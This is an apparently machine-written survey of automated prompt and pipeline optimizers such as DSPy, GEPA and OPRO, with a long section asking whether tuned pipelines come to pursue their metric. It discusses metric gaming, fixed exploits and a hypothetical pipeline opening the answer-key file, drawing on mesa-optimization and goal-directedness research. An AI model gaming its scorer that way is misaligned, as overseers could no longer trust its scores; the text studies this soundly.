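# Automated optimizers for prompts and pipelines in systems built from several language-model calls

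## Systems made of several language-model calls, and how they are tuned

A compound AI system is a program that produces a single answer by making one or more language-model calls, often with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter between them. If the calls run in a set order or under set control rules, the system is a pipeline. Each call in a pipeline is a module, with its own prompt, inputs and outputs. Names in this field overlap. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 methods, treats "multi-agent systems", "language model pipelines" and "language model programs" as labels for much the same thing.

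Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, and in a pipeline one module's output becomes the next module's input, so poor wording in an early prompt harms later steps. Developers long tuned prompts by hand, editing them after looking at some outputs. Since 2023, researchers have published tools that rewrite prompts automatically. OPRO and Promptbreeder (both 2023) search for a better single prompt. DSPy (2023), MIPRO (2024), TextGrad (2024) and GEPA (2025) work on pipelines with several prompts, and newer systems such as Meta-Harness (2026) also rewrite the code around the model. Each is an outer optimizer, a search procedure that changes a pipeline's text, settings or code and keeps what scores better. Most of this tuning happens before deployment, as *MemoHarness* (2026) observes in its review of the earlier tools. Inference-time search, which runs a new search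 for each task, has been studied less.

### A pipeline that searches twice

HotpotQA is a collection of about 113,000 questions whose answers depend on more than one Wikipedia article. For example, a question might ask for the population of the archipelago that a small parish belongs to. A search using the question's own words will probably find the article on the parish, but the system has to read that article to learn the archipelago's name before it can write the query it needs, such as "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

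*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) implements a pipeline for such questions in about a dozen lines of code, using two modules and three model calls. A query module receives the question and writes a search query, and the search tool returns three passages. The query module then runs again with these passages and writes a second query, which returns three more. An answer module receives the question and all the passages and writes the answer. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the question itself as the first query, has a module summarize the results, and uses a separate prompt to write the second query.

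The metric here is exact match, which scores an answer 1 if it agrees with the answer key and 0 if it does not. The comparison usually ignores only capital letters, punctuation and articles, so a correct answer inside a full sentence scores 0.

### What the optimizer changes and what it leaves alone

The most obvious thing to tune is the instruction in each prompt. Agrawal and colleagues started their second-query module with a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. The version GEPA produced fills most of a page. It tells the model to look for documents that the first search missed, warns against paraphrasing the question, and gives the Madeira query as an example.

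An optimizer can also add demonstrations, which are worked input-output examples for the model to imitate. Khattab and colleagues concentrated on these. An optimizer can also change a module's settings, such as how many passages to fetch or which model to call. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) treats the choice of model for each module as a separate thing to tune, alongside the prompts and the way the modules interact. One system may need several kinds of tuning at once. *Optimas* (2025) tunes all four modules of its HotpotQA pipeline through their prompts, while in other pipelines it picks models from a list, searches over numerical settings or trains a module's weights. Finally, an optimizer can change the control code, for example by adding a third search or a rule that stops after the first search if the answer has already been found. Lee and colleagues call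 methods that can make such changes "flexible structure" and methods that only fill in a given layout "fixed structure".

Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, without changing the prompt. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) adapts one such method, GRPO, to programs with several modules and reports an average gain of 7% over the untrained model. This training requires access to the weights, which the makers of many leading models do not provide, and it can change the model's behaviour on prompts unrelated to the task. Tuned text can be read by anyone and affects the model only while it is in the prompt, so deleting it restores the old behaviour. DSPy's BetterTogether optimizer combines the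 two approaches by running a prompt tuner and a weight trainer one after the other.

### The problem in symbols

Agrawal and colleagues write a compound system as Φ = (M, C, X, Y), where M is the list of modules, C is the control flow, and X and Y are the formats of the system's input and output. The control flow is the code that decides when each module runs and on what input. Each module Mᵢ consists of a prompt πᵢ, the weights θᵢ of the model it calls, and its own input and output formats. Π stands for all the prompts and Θ for all the weights.

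A task is a pair (x, m), where x is the input and m is whatever the scorer needs, in the example the question and its entry in the answer key. The metric μ takes the system's output and m, and returns a number from 0 to 1. Tasks come from a distribution T, which one can think of as the endless supply of questions that the pipeline might face. A rollout is one complete run of the pipeline on one task, followed by scoring, and B is the number of rollouts that the optimizer may spend. The general statement in *GEPA* covers prompts and weights alike, so that prompt tuning and reinforcement learning can compete on the same terms. With the weights frozen, which is how GEPA itself operates and how Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, restates the problem, it becomes:

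Π* = arg max over Π of E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ], with (x, m) drawn from T and at most B rollouts

The goal is to find the prompts that give the highest expected score on tasks of this kind, while running the pipeline at most B times. For the question-answering pipeline, the expected score is the share of all such questions, including those not yet asked, that the pipeline would answer in the same terms as the answer key.

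No one can solve this problem exactly, because there are too many possible prompts to list and the expectation is over tasks that the optimizer has no access to. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024) calls the problem intractable and looks for approximate strategies, which all the tools also use.

### Propose, run, score, keep or discard

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general algorithm that the approximations share. An optimizer model, the language model that writes the changes, proposes one, such as a new instruction for the query module. The pipeline with that change is a candidate. The task model, which does the work inside the pipeline, runs the candidate on a batch of questions, and the scorer computes the average score. The optimizer records the result, keeps or discards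 the candidate, and proposes again. When the budget runs out, it returns the best candidate found.

The tools differ mostly in the information they use to propose candidates and the rule they use to keep them. GEPA, for instance, first tests each proposal on three training questions and runs a full evaluation only if the score on those three improves.

Chen tested how much of the benefit comes from proposing and selecting prompts alone. His stripped-down version shows the optimizer model a few random examples, asks for a prompt, scores it, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It doesn't track past failures or try to repair an existing prompt. On HotpotQA it ran for 20 rounds, each with 50 validation questions and one call to write the prompt, which he counts as 1,020 rollouts. Over six benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini as the task model, it matched GEPA's average accuracy with 55% fewer rollouts.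 GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA, while the simple version did better on tasks that require following instructions precisely. The comparison used a single random seed and unequal budgets, but it still gives good reason to suspect that proposing and selecting account for much of what the more elaborate tools achieve.

### One score for several modules

When the pipeline gives a wrong answer, exact match returns 0 whether the first query was too vague or both queries were good but the answer module put the right number inside a sentence. There is no answer key for the queries. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call this the credit assignment challenge, because the optimizer must decide which module's text to change using a metric that scores only the task as a whole.

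Backpropagation solves the corresponding problem in a neural network by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. Lee and colleagues point out that this calculation requires every step to be differentiable. A pipeline passes text through a search engine and ordinary code, so it has no derivative.

When an optimizer changes one module at a time, a real improvement to that module may not show up in the final score until another module improves too. Suppose the searches find the right passages for 40% of questions, and the answer module, given the right passages, produces an answer in the accepted form only one time in ten. The pipeline scores 4%. A new instruction that doubles the success of the searches raises the score to 8%, but on a batch of 50 questions that is a difference of only two correct answers, and the optimizer could easily discard the instruction. Tuning is harder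 still when modules share a prompt. In Khattab and colleagues' pipeline, the same instruction governs both searches, and advice to look for what the passages leave out is useless for the first search, when there are no passages yet.

Pipelines have too many possible combinations of instructions and demonstrations to test them all. One standard setting of MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations. With that many options for each of two modules, there are 18⁴, or 104,976, possible pipelines, far more than the few thousand rollouts available. The tools therefore estimate indirectly which parts of a pipeline help or hurt its results. MIPRO fits a statistical model to past scores, TextGrad passes written criticism back from module to module, and GEPA uses a language model to diagnose what went wrong from the record of a run.

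### Training, validation and test sets

The optimizer cannot access the whole distribution T, so it works on a sample, which researchers usually divide into three sets with no task in common. The optimizer learns from the training set, where it may read the questions, the answers and the pipeline's mistakes. It uses the validation set to choose among candidates. The researchers keep the test set out of the search and run the starting pipeline and the chosen one on it at the end. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test questions. Their optimizers had access to the validation scores but not the validation questions. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, instead let their optimizer read validation examples too, from the second round on. When they deliberately broke the separation by giving the optimizer the test examples as feedback,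 test accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the test examples stayed hidden.

Even an optimizer that never reads a validation question will overstate its gain on the validation set, because it picks the winner by that very score. Every measured score is partly luck, and the highest of many scores probably had good luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If no candidate is truly better than the starting prompt, the best of k candidates will still appear better by about

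(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation, from task to task, of the difference between a candidate's score and the starting prompt's. More attempts raise the illusory gain, and more validation tasks shrink it, though slowly. In one of their GEPA runs on HotpotQA, with 9 candidates, 100 validation questions and σ = 0.181, the formula gives 3.8 points. The gain that GEPA actually found was 1.3 points, and on held-out questions the new prompt did 0.8 points worse than the old one. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the formula gives 3.4 points for a run that gained 6.0, and there 4.4 points survived on held-out problems. The formula treats candidates as independent when they are usually variations on one another, so the authors offer it as a rough guide and no more.

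This explanation does not cover every failure. In the same study, SkillOpt, a tool that edits a file of instructions placed before the task, raised its validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but accuracy on held-out questions fell by 3.2 points. Luck in choosing the best of 20 edits seems too small to explain a swing of that size. However, the validation run began at 62%, while the plain prompt scored 82% on the held-out questions, so part of the rise may have been recovery from a bad start.

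Most gains shrink less than this on test data. Mitra and Mahmud's edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on test. With MIPRO on the two-search pipeline, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues measured a gain of 13.6 points on training questions and 10.3 on test questions. *SPLICE* (2026) reports a case in which the winning prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points in validation but only 0.1 on test. A noisy scorer adds to the problem. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 validation tasks and a model judge, which is a language model used as the scorer. The score on 500 test tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than the one in validation, which the paper attributes to the small sample and the judge's noise.

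These comparisons are rightly between gains, because a test score may be lower than a development score simply because the test questions are harder. Khattab and colleagues' tuned pipeline scored 48.7% on development questions and 39.6% on test questions, but the same pipeline with randomly chosen demonstrations also dropped, from 36.9% to 31.2%. The gain from tuning was therefore 11.8 points on the development questions and 8.4 on the test questions, a difference of 3.4 points, compared with the 9.1-point drop in the tuned pipeline's raw score.

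DSPy's documentation advises users of prompt optimizers to start with 20% of their examples for training and 80% for validation, roughly the reverse of the usual split for neural networks. The larger validation share makes sense because chance affects the results at that stage.

### Getting better at the task, or pursuing the score

A held-out test can establish that a gain in the metric is real, but not what sort of pipeline produced it. Exact match rises when a pipeline writes better queries, and also when it learns the answer key's usual phrasing. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA's improvement on MATH-500 with one of their two models came mainly from answers in the expected format. Whether that counts as metric gaming, raising the score without doing the intended task better, depends on whether the format was part of the task. A pipeline might also open the file with the answer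 key if it had access, because that too raises the score. Such behaviour would be a sign of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its choosing whatever means serve a given goal. An outer optimizer selects for its metric, but does a pipeline tuned this way come to pursue the metric as a goal, or does it only get better at the task?

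## What it would mean for a tuned pipeline to pursue its metric

Suppose an outer optimizer raises the two-search pipeline's exact-match score from 40% to 50%, and the gain holds on test questions. At least four explanations fit those numbers equally well.

The simplest explanation for a tuned pipeline's higher score is that it has become better at the task. The new instructions produce better queries, so the right passages reach the answer module more often and more of the answers are true. Someone who had never seen the answer key would also think the pipeline had improved.

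The gain could instead come from a fixed exploit, a rule that raises the score without improving the answers. Suppose most yes-or-no questions in the collection have the answer "yes". An instruction to answer "yes" whenever the passages don't settle the question will raise the score. The model follows this rule as it would any other, and nothing in the pipeline refers to scoring.

In a score-seeking pipeline, the prompt or the model's reasoning represents the metric, and the pipeline picks the answer it predicts will score highest. It chooses between "USA" and "United States" by which form is more likely to be in the answer key. It would also open the answer-key file if it could.

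Finally, there may be a steering loop, in which the frozen pipeline has no goal, but the optimizer, scorer and pipeline together move toward higher scores for as long as someone keeps them running.

### What would tell them apart

These accounts can be true at the same time. One prompt may both improve the searches and contain the rule about "yes", and a steering loop may produce any kind of pipeline. The accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when something changes after tuning.

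| Account | The metric now rewards a full sentence with evidence | "Yes" and "no" become equally common answers | Questions now concern a company's own documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The facts stay right, though bare answers lose points | No loss | Much of the gain carries over |
| Fixed exploit | The rule stays in force, whatever it now earns | The pipeline keeps answering "yes" and the gain disappears | The rule applies whether or not it pays |
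| Score-seeking | Answers change form once the pipeline has information about the new metric | The pipeline drops the rule and uses other ways to score | Answers follow whatever clues there are to the new scoring |
| Steering loop | The frozen pipeline stays the same, and another round of tuning produces full sentences | Another round removes the rule | Another round fits the new documents, if someone supplies tasks and a scorer |

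The score-seeking predictions apply only if the pipeline's input includes information about the change. An experimenter could supply this in a note alongside the question. But an untuned model given the same note would probably adapt too, because language models follow instructions, so adaptation alone is weak evidence of score-seeking. Stronger evidence would be a tuned pipeline that adapts to information about the scorer more than its untuned version does, especially where the score and the task conflict. For example, if the note states that the answer key has the wrong population for the archipelago, a pipeline that had only gained skill would still give the correct figure, while a score-seeking one would give the figure in the key.

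When a team retunes a pipeline's prompts every week, the tuning fits them to each new metric, but any one frozen version would have kept behaving the same way after the metric changed. It is easy to mistake this repeated tuning for a pipeline that seeks a high score.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process repeatedly builds an option and gets feedback on how good it is, and only the option it finally returns matters. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world, and each move affects what it can do next.

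An outer optimizer is a selection process, so trying a bad prompt uses up only part of its budget. The pipeline answering a live question is closer to a control process, since its first query decides which passages the second can build on, and it has no answer key to check against. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent inside its environment must optimize something that is not of type "function", so it cannot feed in different actions and compare the results. The outer optimizer has such a function because it can call the scorer on one candidate after another.

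Demski uses a series of examples to ask when a controller becomes an agent. A bottle cap senses nothing. A thermostat corrects the temperature when it drifts. A plant makes many such corrections at once, without an explicit target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world but steer by formula rather than by comparing plans. A chess program compares many moves before making one. Demski suspects that something agent-like appears earlier in this series than the chess program.

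If that is right, a pipeline could pursue its metric without ever listing and comparing options. A pipeline that rewords its query whenever the passages are off topic works like a thermostat, and correcting irrelevance is part of doing the task well. A pipeline that reworded its answer whenever the predicted score was low would have the same structure, but its target would be the metric.

Demski is not sure that the distinction between selection and control is sharp. Selection can be described as offline, where only the end result counts, and control as online, where every outcome counts, but evolution selects online. Demski also notes that a good search contains a controller, because each evaluation uses resources and the search must choose well what to test next. This is true of any prompt optimizer limited to a few hundred rollouts. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control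 may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself.

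Training also involves a search, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. Sometimes the system it finds is itself an optimizer, which they call a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward there, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which the agent had learned. Similarly, in the question-answering example, "match the key" and "give the true answer briefly" agree on most tuning questions.

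Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training will favour a learned optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still in play. The base optimizer has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of task, each needing its own strategy. The learned system can spend x bits searching on the task in hand, and building a system able to do that costs the base optimizer f(x) bits. The rest of P goes into ready-made rules, spread over all N kinds of task. The best x is

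x* = arg max over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

One more bit of search at run time adds one bit on every task, but building it takes f′(x) bits away from the ready-made rules, or f′(x)/N for each of the N kinds of task. The extra search is therefore worthwhile whenever f′(x) is less than N. If each extra bit takes 50 bits to build, adding more search is worthwhile with 100 kinds of task but not with 10.

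Prompt tuning changes both sides of this comparison. Gradient descent has to build a search procedure out of weights, but a language model can already compare options when prompted to. A single instruction to draft three answers and return the one most likely to count as correct is enough to set up a small search with the metric as its objective, so f(x) is low. N is the number of tasks that need different strategies, and HotpotQA questions vary far more in subject than in method. The same two-step search works for most of them, so run-time search can add little. A pipeline that fixes bugs in unfamiliar software would gain much more from it.

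Hubinger and colleagues infer from their model that training systems on narrow tasks should make learned optimizers less likely. They also expect a penalty on running time to favour ready-made rules over search. By the same reasoning, a metric that penalized each model call should discourage search inside a pipeline.

Demski objects that the framework leaves out powerful controllers that do no search. Hubinger and colleagues themselves acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether a given model is an optimizer, because nobody has a general and precise definition of one and neural networks are hard to read. Pipelines are easier to check when the search is in the prompt or the control code, because a developer can find it by reading them.

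### Why selection for a score need not produce a score-seeker

A pipeline that an optimizer selected for its score does not necessarily pursue that score. Alex Turner makes the equivalent argument about reinforcement learning in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets plenty of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Because the definition concerns only the agent's choices, it covers agents that do no internal search.

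Turner's argument, which a later note limits to policy-gradient methods, starts from how reward enters training. The algorithm uses reward to adjust the weights, which strengthens the computations that led to the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's routines for spotting trash and picking it up. The robot may later be able to predict that pressing the button would change its own weights, but training has never strengthened a plan to press it. Pressing it would also weaken the robot's tendency to put trash away, so a robot whose goal is to put trash away has a reason not to press it.

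Turner grants that training selects for high reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as redness accompanied the doors. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but most people pursue other things.

The point about selection applies unchanged to a tuned prompt. If better queries and short answers always go with a higher score, selecting for the score selects for those habits, and a score-seeking pipeline has no advantage over a merely skilful one. The point about mechanism applies less well, because the optimizer model sees scores, and in some tools the answer key, and can write a sentence about how the scorer works into the prompt even if the task model's reasoning had never touched on scoring. Turner's robot would have had to arrive at such thoughts by itself before training could strengthen them. Language models have also been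 trained on a great deal of text about tests and grading before tuning starts, and Turner says in the essay that he had not yet analysed what pretraining changes.

The argument about selection also has a gap, because it depends on the score tracking task performance throughout training. If the scorer makes mistakes on the tuning tasks, a pipeline that exploits them will outscore one that only does the tasks. A fixed exploit is enough when the mistakes are all of one kind, but when they vary from task to task, a general habit of working out what the scorer accepts should do better, for the same reason that a large N favours search in the toy model. Turner's conclusion is also weaker for systems that choose actions by predicting their reward, and he accepts that an agent explicitly designed to maximize reward will maximize it.

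### Services that need not be agents

A pipeline that stops after answering questions looks more like a service than an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even very advanced AI could be a large collection of services that perform bounded tasks, including developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product among others. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he similarly argued that AI technology as a whole produces agents but is not itself an agent.

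Drexler holds that strong optimization can be a strong constraint. Optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and it can narrow what the system does. GEPA's long second-query instruction fits this description. Drexler also holds that a system composed of rational agents need not maximize any utility function of its own. By that reasoning, a pipeline's query module could pursue relevant passages and its answer module could pursue brevity without the pipeline as a whole pursuing anything.

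Drexler allows that behaviour can look goal-seeking without an agent behind it. He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows toward light, and denies that a system with tropisms is equivalent to an agent with a will. The word suits a steering loop, which drifts toward whatever the scorer rewards without any part of it needing a plan.

Optimization constrains only what the metric measures. Exact match penalizes long answers but does not measure where a short answer came from, so tuning against it will not rule out reading the answer key. The task is also bounded only if the pipeline's access is bounded, and an optimizer that edits control code may give the pipeline new tools. Drexler's report lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study, and a loop that repeatedly rewrites a service for a higher score seems a good place to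 study them.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the question into one of prediction. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their measure compares two predictions of a system's decisions, one from the hypothesis that it pursues a goal U and one from pure chance:

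MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π is the system's actual behaviour, D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the system has when it decides, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. For every level of competence at U, the model policy π′ is the most random policy that achieves that level, so the only assumption behind the prediction is that the system pursues U that well.

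Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy also predicts "toward the cheese" with probability 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Predicting each direction with probability 0.5 gives −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

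The same arithmetic applies to a pipeline. Suppose the answer module always has the right fact and chooses only whether to give it as a bare phrase, which exact match accepts, or as a full sentence, which exact match rejects. If tuning raises the share of bare phrases from 80% to 100%, the module's goal-directedness toward exact match rises from 0.19 to 0.69. A one-line instruction to answer in a bare phrase would have the same effect, so on the tuning distribution the measure cannot distinguish a module that follows a fixed rule from one that chooses answers to raise its score.

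The measure also needs care when the metric changes. If a new metric accepted only full sentences, the frozen module would fail every time but still score 0.69, because the formula gives perfect avoidance of a goal the same score as perfect pursuit. A test with changed metrics would need the signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention, which makes such values negative.

MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments in a small grid world with a cliff, where they made the goal easier by enlarging the target area. The optimal policy's goal-directedness toward the reward fell, since success at an easy task is weak evidence of aiming at it. Likewise, a pipeline's success on a lenient metric would be weak evidence that it pursues that metric. They add that the result depends heavily on which variables one measures. Any deterministic system is perfectly directed toward its own actions if the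 utility function can be complicated enough, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, because only true goals should keep predicting behaviour well in new conditions.

### How much of its ability a model uses

A system may also fail because it lacks the ability, whatever it aims at. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could have achieved:

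GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of its abilities − random return)

The return is the expected score on the task. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random choice gives 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring ability would allow 17 cm. If the model reaches 16 cm, its GD is 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible gain over random choice. A model that measures poorly can still have a GD of 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

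Everitt and colleagues assessed what a model was able to do by testing each part of the task separately. In a simulated world of three to five blocks, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had random error. In one test, it only had to report the height of a block. The larger tasks were to build the tallest two-block tower, to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible, to carry out such a plan despite random disturbances, and to do all of this without knowing the heights beforehand. The researchers then used the errors on the separate tests to run 10,000 simulations per setting, estimating how well the model would do if it worked as carefully throughout as it had on those tests.

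Most of the eight models, which dated from early 2025 or before, fell short of that. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. The measure is also distinct from success, since some models did a task imperfectly while using nearly all the ability they had.

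Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the system prompt encouraged it to "really go for it", and worse ones when it was told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, the model fell well short of its estimated ability, but an optimizer could find sentences of this kind. A tuned pipeline might therefore become more goal-directed in this sense by working harder at the task in its prompt, without pursuing the score. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their method measures directedness only toward the stated goal, not toward any others the model may have.

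### Looking inside the model

Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and also examined its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move step by step to a goal square in grids with walls. The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

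A more revealing test added a key to grids that had no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. A model in a pipeline presumably has such associations too, so not every odd choice it makes after tuning comes from the metric.

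For the internal part, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of the grid from the model's activations. The probes recovered about 70% of the squares and roughly located the goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the map recovered from the model, so many mistakes may come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Other probes predicted the next move with 66% accuracy after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing.

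The causal evidence is weaker. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations to make the model act as if the goal were elsewhere, but its moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. One might look for a representation of the scorer in a pipeline's task model in the same way, but only if that model has open weights.

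### Is the goal in the system or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such method measures a property of the system. In their view, these methods measure how well a formal model fits the system, and a different model would give a different result. They ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Its behaviour in the grid fits all three. A pipeline's goal is ambiguous in the same way, since "match the key" and "answer as Wikipedia would" predict nearly the same outputs on HotpotQA.

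They also object to internal methods, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and there may be no single pattern to look for. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from the weights which task a network had learned. This is evidence against reading goals from raw weights, but it applies less to Arghal and colleagues, who read activations while the model was working on a task. A goal also doesn't have to be wholly inside the system, since a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow may still be heading for the cheese.

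Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of several interacting agents, but they accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. That is largely enough here, since MacDermott and colleagues, following Dennett, already define goal-directedness by its usefulness for prediction. Even if the observer partly chooses which goals to consider, two observers who disagree about what a goal is can still check whether "it gives whatever the key contains" or "it gives the true answer" better predicts what a pipeline does when the key is wrong.

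### Comparing a pipeline before and after tuning

None of these studies follows a system through tuning. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a grid world, and Arghal and colleagues tested a single model. Everitt and colleagues tested models without a surrounding pipeline and left a systematic study of prompts and fine-tuning to later work.

One could adapt their method, though, by testing each module of the question-answering pipeline separately (for example, giving the answer module the right passages) and then estimating how the whole pipeline would score if every module always did that well. If tuning raised both this estimate and the actual score, the pipeline would have gained ability. If only the actual score rose, the pipeline would be using more of the ability it already had. Doing the calculation with exact match as the return, and again with the judgement of people who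 check the facts, would show whether the gain was in the task or only in the score. One would still need to change the scorer or the key to distinguish a fixed exploit from score-seeking.

The main difficulty is that tuning rewrites the prompts that would be used to test the modules. An answer module with a tuned prompt may do better when tested alone because the new prompt explains the task more clearly, or because it describes the scorer. The experimenter would have to decide which of these improvements counts as ability, and the measured goal-directedness would depend on that decision.

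## OPRO: a language model proposes instructions from a list of past scores

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) is a simple example of using a language model as an optimizer. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asked it for a better one. OPRO tunes a single instruction for a single model call, so it doesn't have to work out how much each module contributed to the score.

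### APE, the forerunner

A year earlier, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. APE gives a language model a few input-output pairs and asks for the instruction that could have produced the outputs. From "hot, cold" and "tall, short", for instance, the model might infer "Write the opposite of the word". APE collects many such guesses and scores each on a small random part of the training data. It then drops the weak ones and tests the rest on more examples, so most of the computing goes to instructions that look promising.

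With InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in a set of short language exercises and on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

Zhou and colleagues also tried repeating the process by having the model write variations on each of the best instructions so far, without showing it any scores. The pool improved on average, but the best instruction in it usually stayed the same, so they left this step out of the standard method.

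### One step of OPRO

The text that OPRO gives the optimizer model is the meta-prompt. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, it contains the best 20 instructions so far, sorted from the lowest score to the highest. After these come three example problems with their answers and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. Here is an invented meta-prompt for the answer module of the question-answering pipeline, cut down to four earlier instructions and one example:

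```
Below are some instructions with their scores from 0 to 100.
Higher scores are better.

Explain your answer to the question.      4
Answer the question.                     31
Answer the question briefly.             38
Answer the question in a few words.      45

Your instruction will go before problems like this one:
Question: Which archipelago does the parish belong to?
Correct answer: Madeira

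Write a new instruction that differs from all of the above
and scores as high as possible.
```

The optimizer model might reply with "Give only the name, number or date that answers the question". If this instruction scores 52, it goes at the bottom of the list, right before the example, and later proposals will probably resemble it.

In each step, the optimizer model answers the same meta-prompt eight times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The task model, which Yang and colleagues confusingly call the "scorer LLM", then tries each new instruction on a fixed sample of 3.5% of the 7,473 training problems, and the instruction's score is the share of correct answers. The program adds the new instructions to the list, keeps the best 20, and starts the next step. A full run of 200 steps can test 1,600 instructions on about 260 problems each, for a total of more than 400,000 rollouts,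 compared with about a thousand for Chen's stripped-down optimizer on HotpotQA.

The paper calls the list an "optimization trajectory", but sorting by score loses the order in which the instructions were proposed, and bad attempts soon drop out. The optimizer model therefore has a record of what worked best, but little record of what failed and none of what it tried last.

### Lines and routes

Yang and colleagues first tried the loop on mathematical problems whose best answer they could check. In linear regression, the model had to find the slope w and intercept b of the line behind 50 noisy data points. The prompt left out the formula, because a model can often calculate the answer from it, and gave only earlier pairs of w and b with the error of each. If the error fell from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three tested models to try (8, 4) next. When the true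 values were in the region of the starting guesses, GPT-4 found them in four to six steps on average. When the true slope was 36 and the intercept −1, far outside that region, it took about 50 steps.

"Large Language Models as Optimizers" also tests OPRO on the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. With 10 points, all three models found the shortest route in all five test problems. With 20 points, GPT-4 found it in two of five, and with 50 points no model found it. GPT-4's routes through 50 points were 11% longer than the best possible, and GPT-3.5-turbo's were 133% longer. A simple rule that builds a route by inserting one distant point at a time produced routes 9.8% longer than the best possible.

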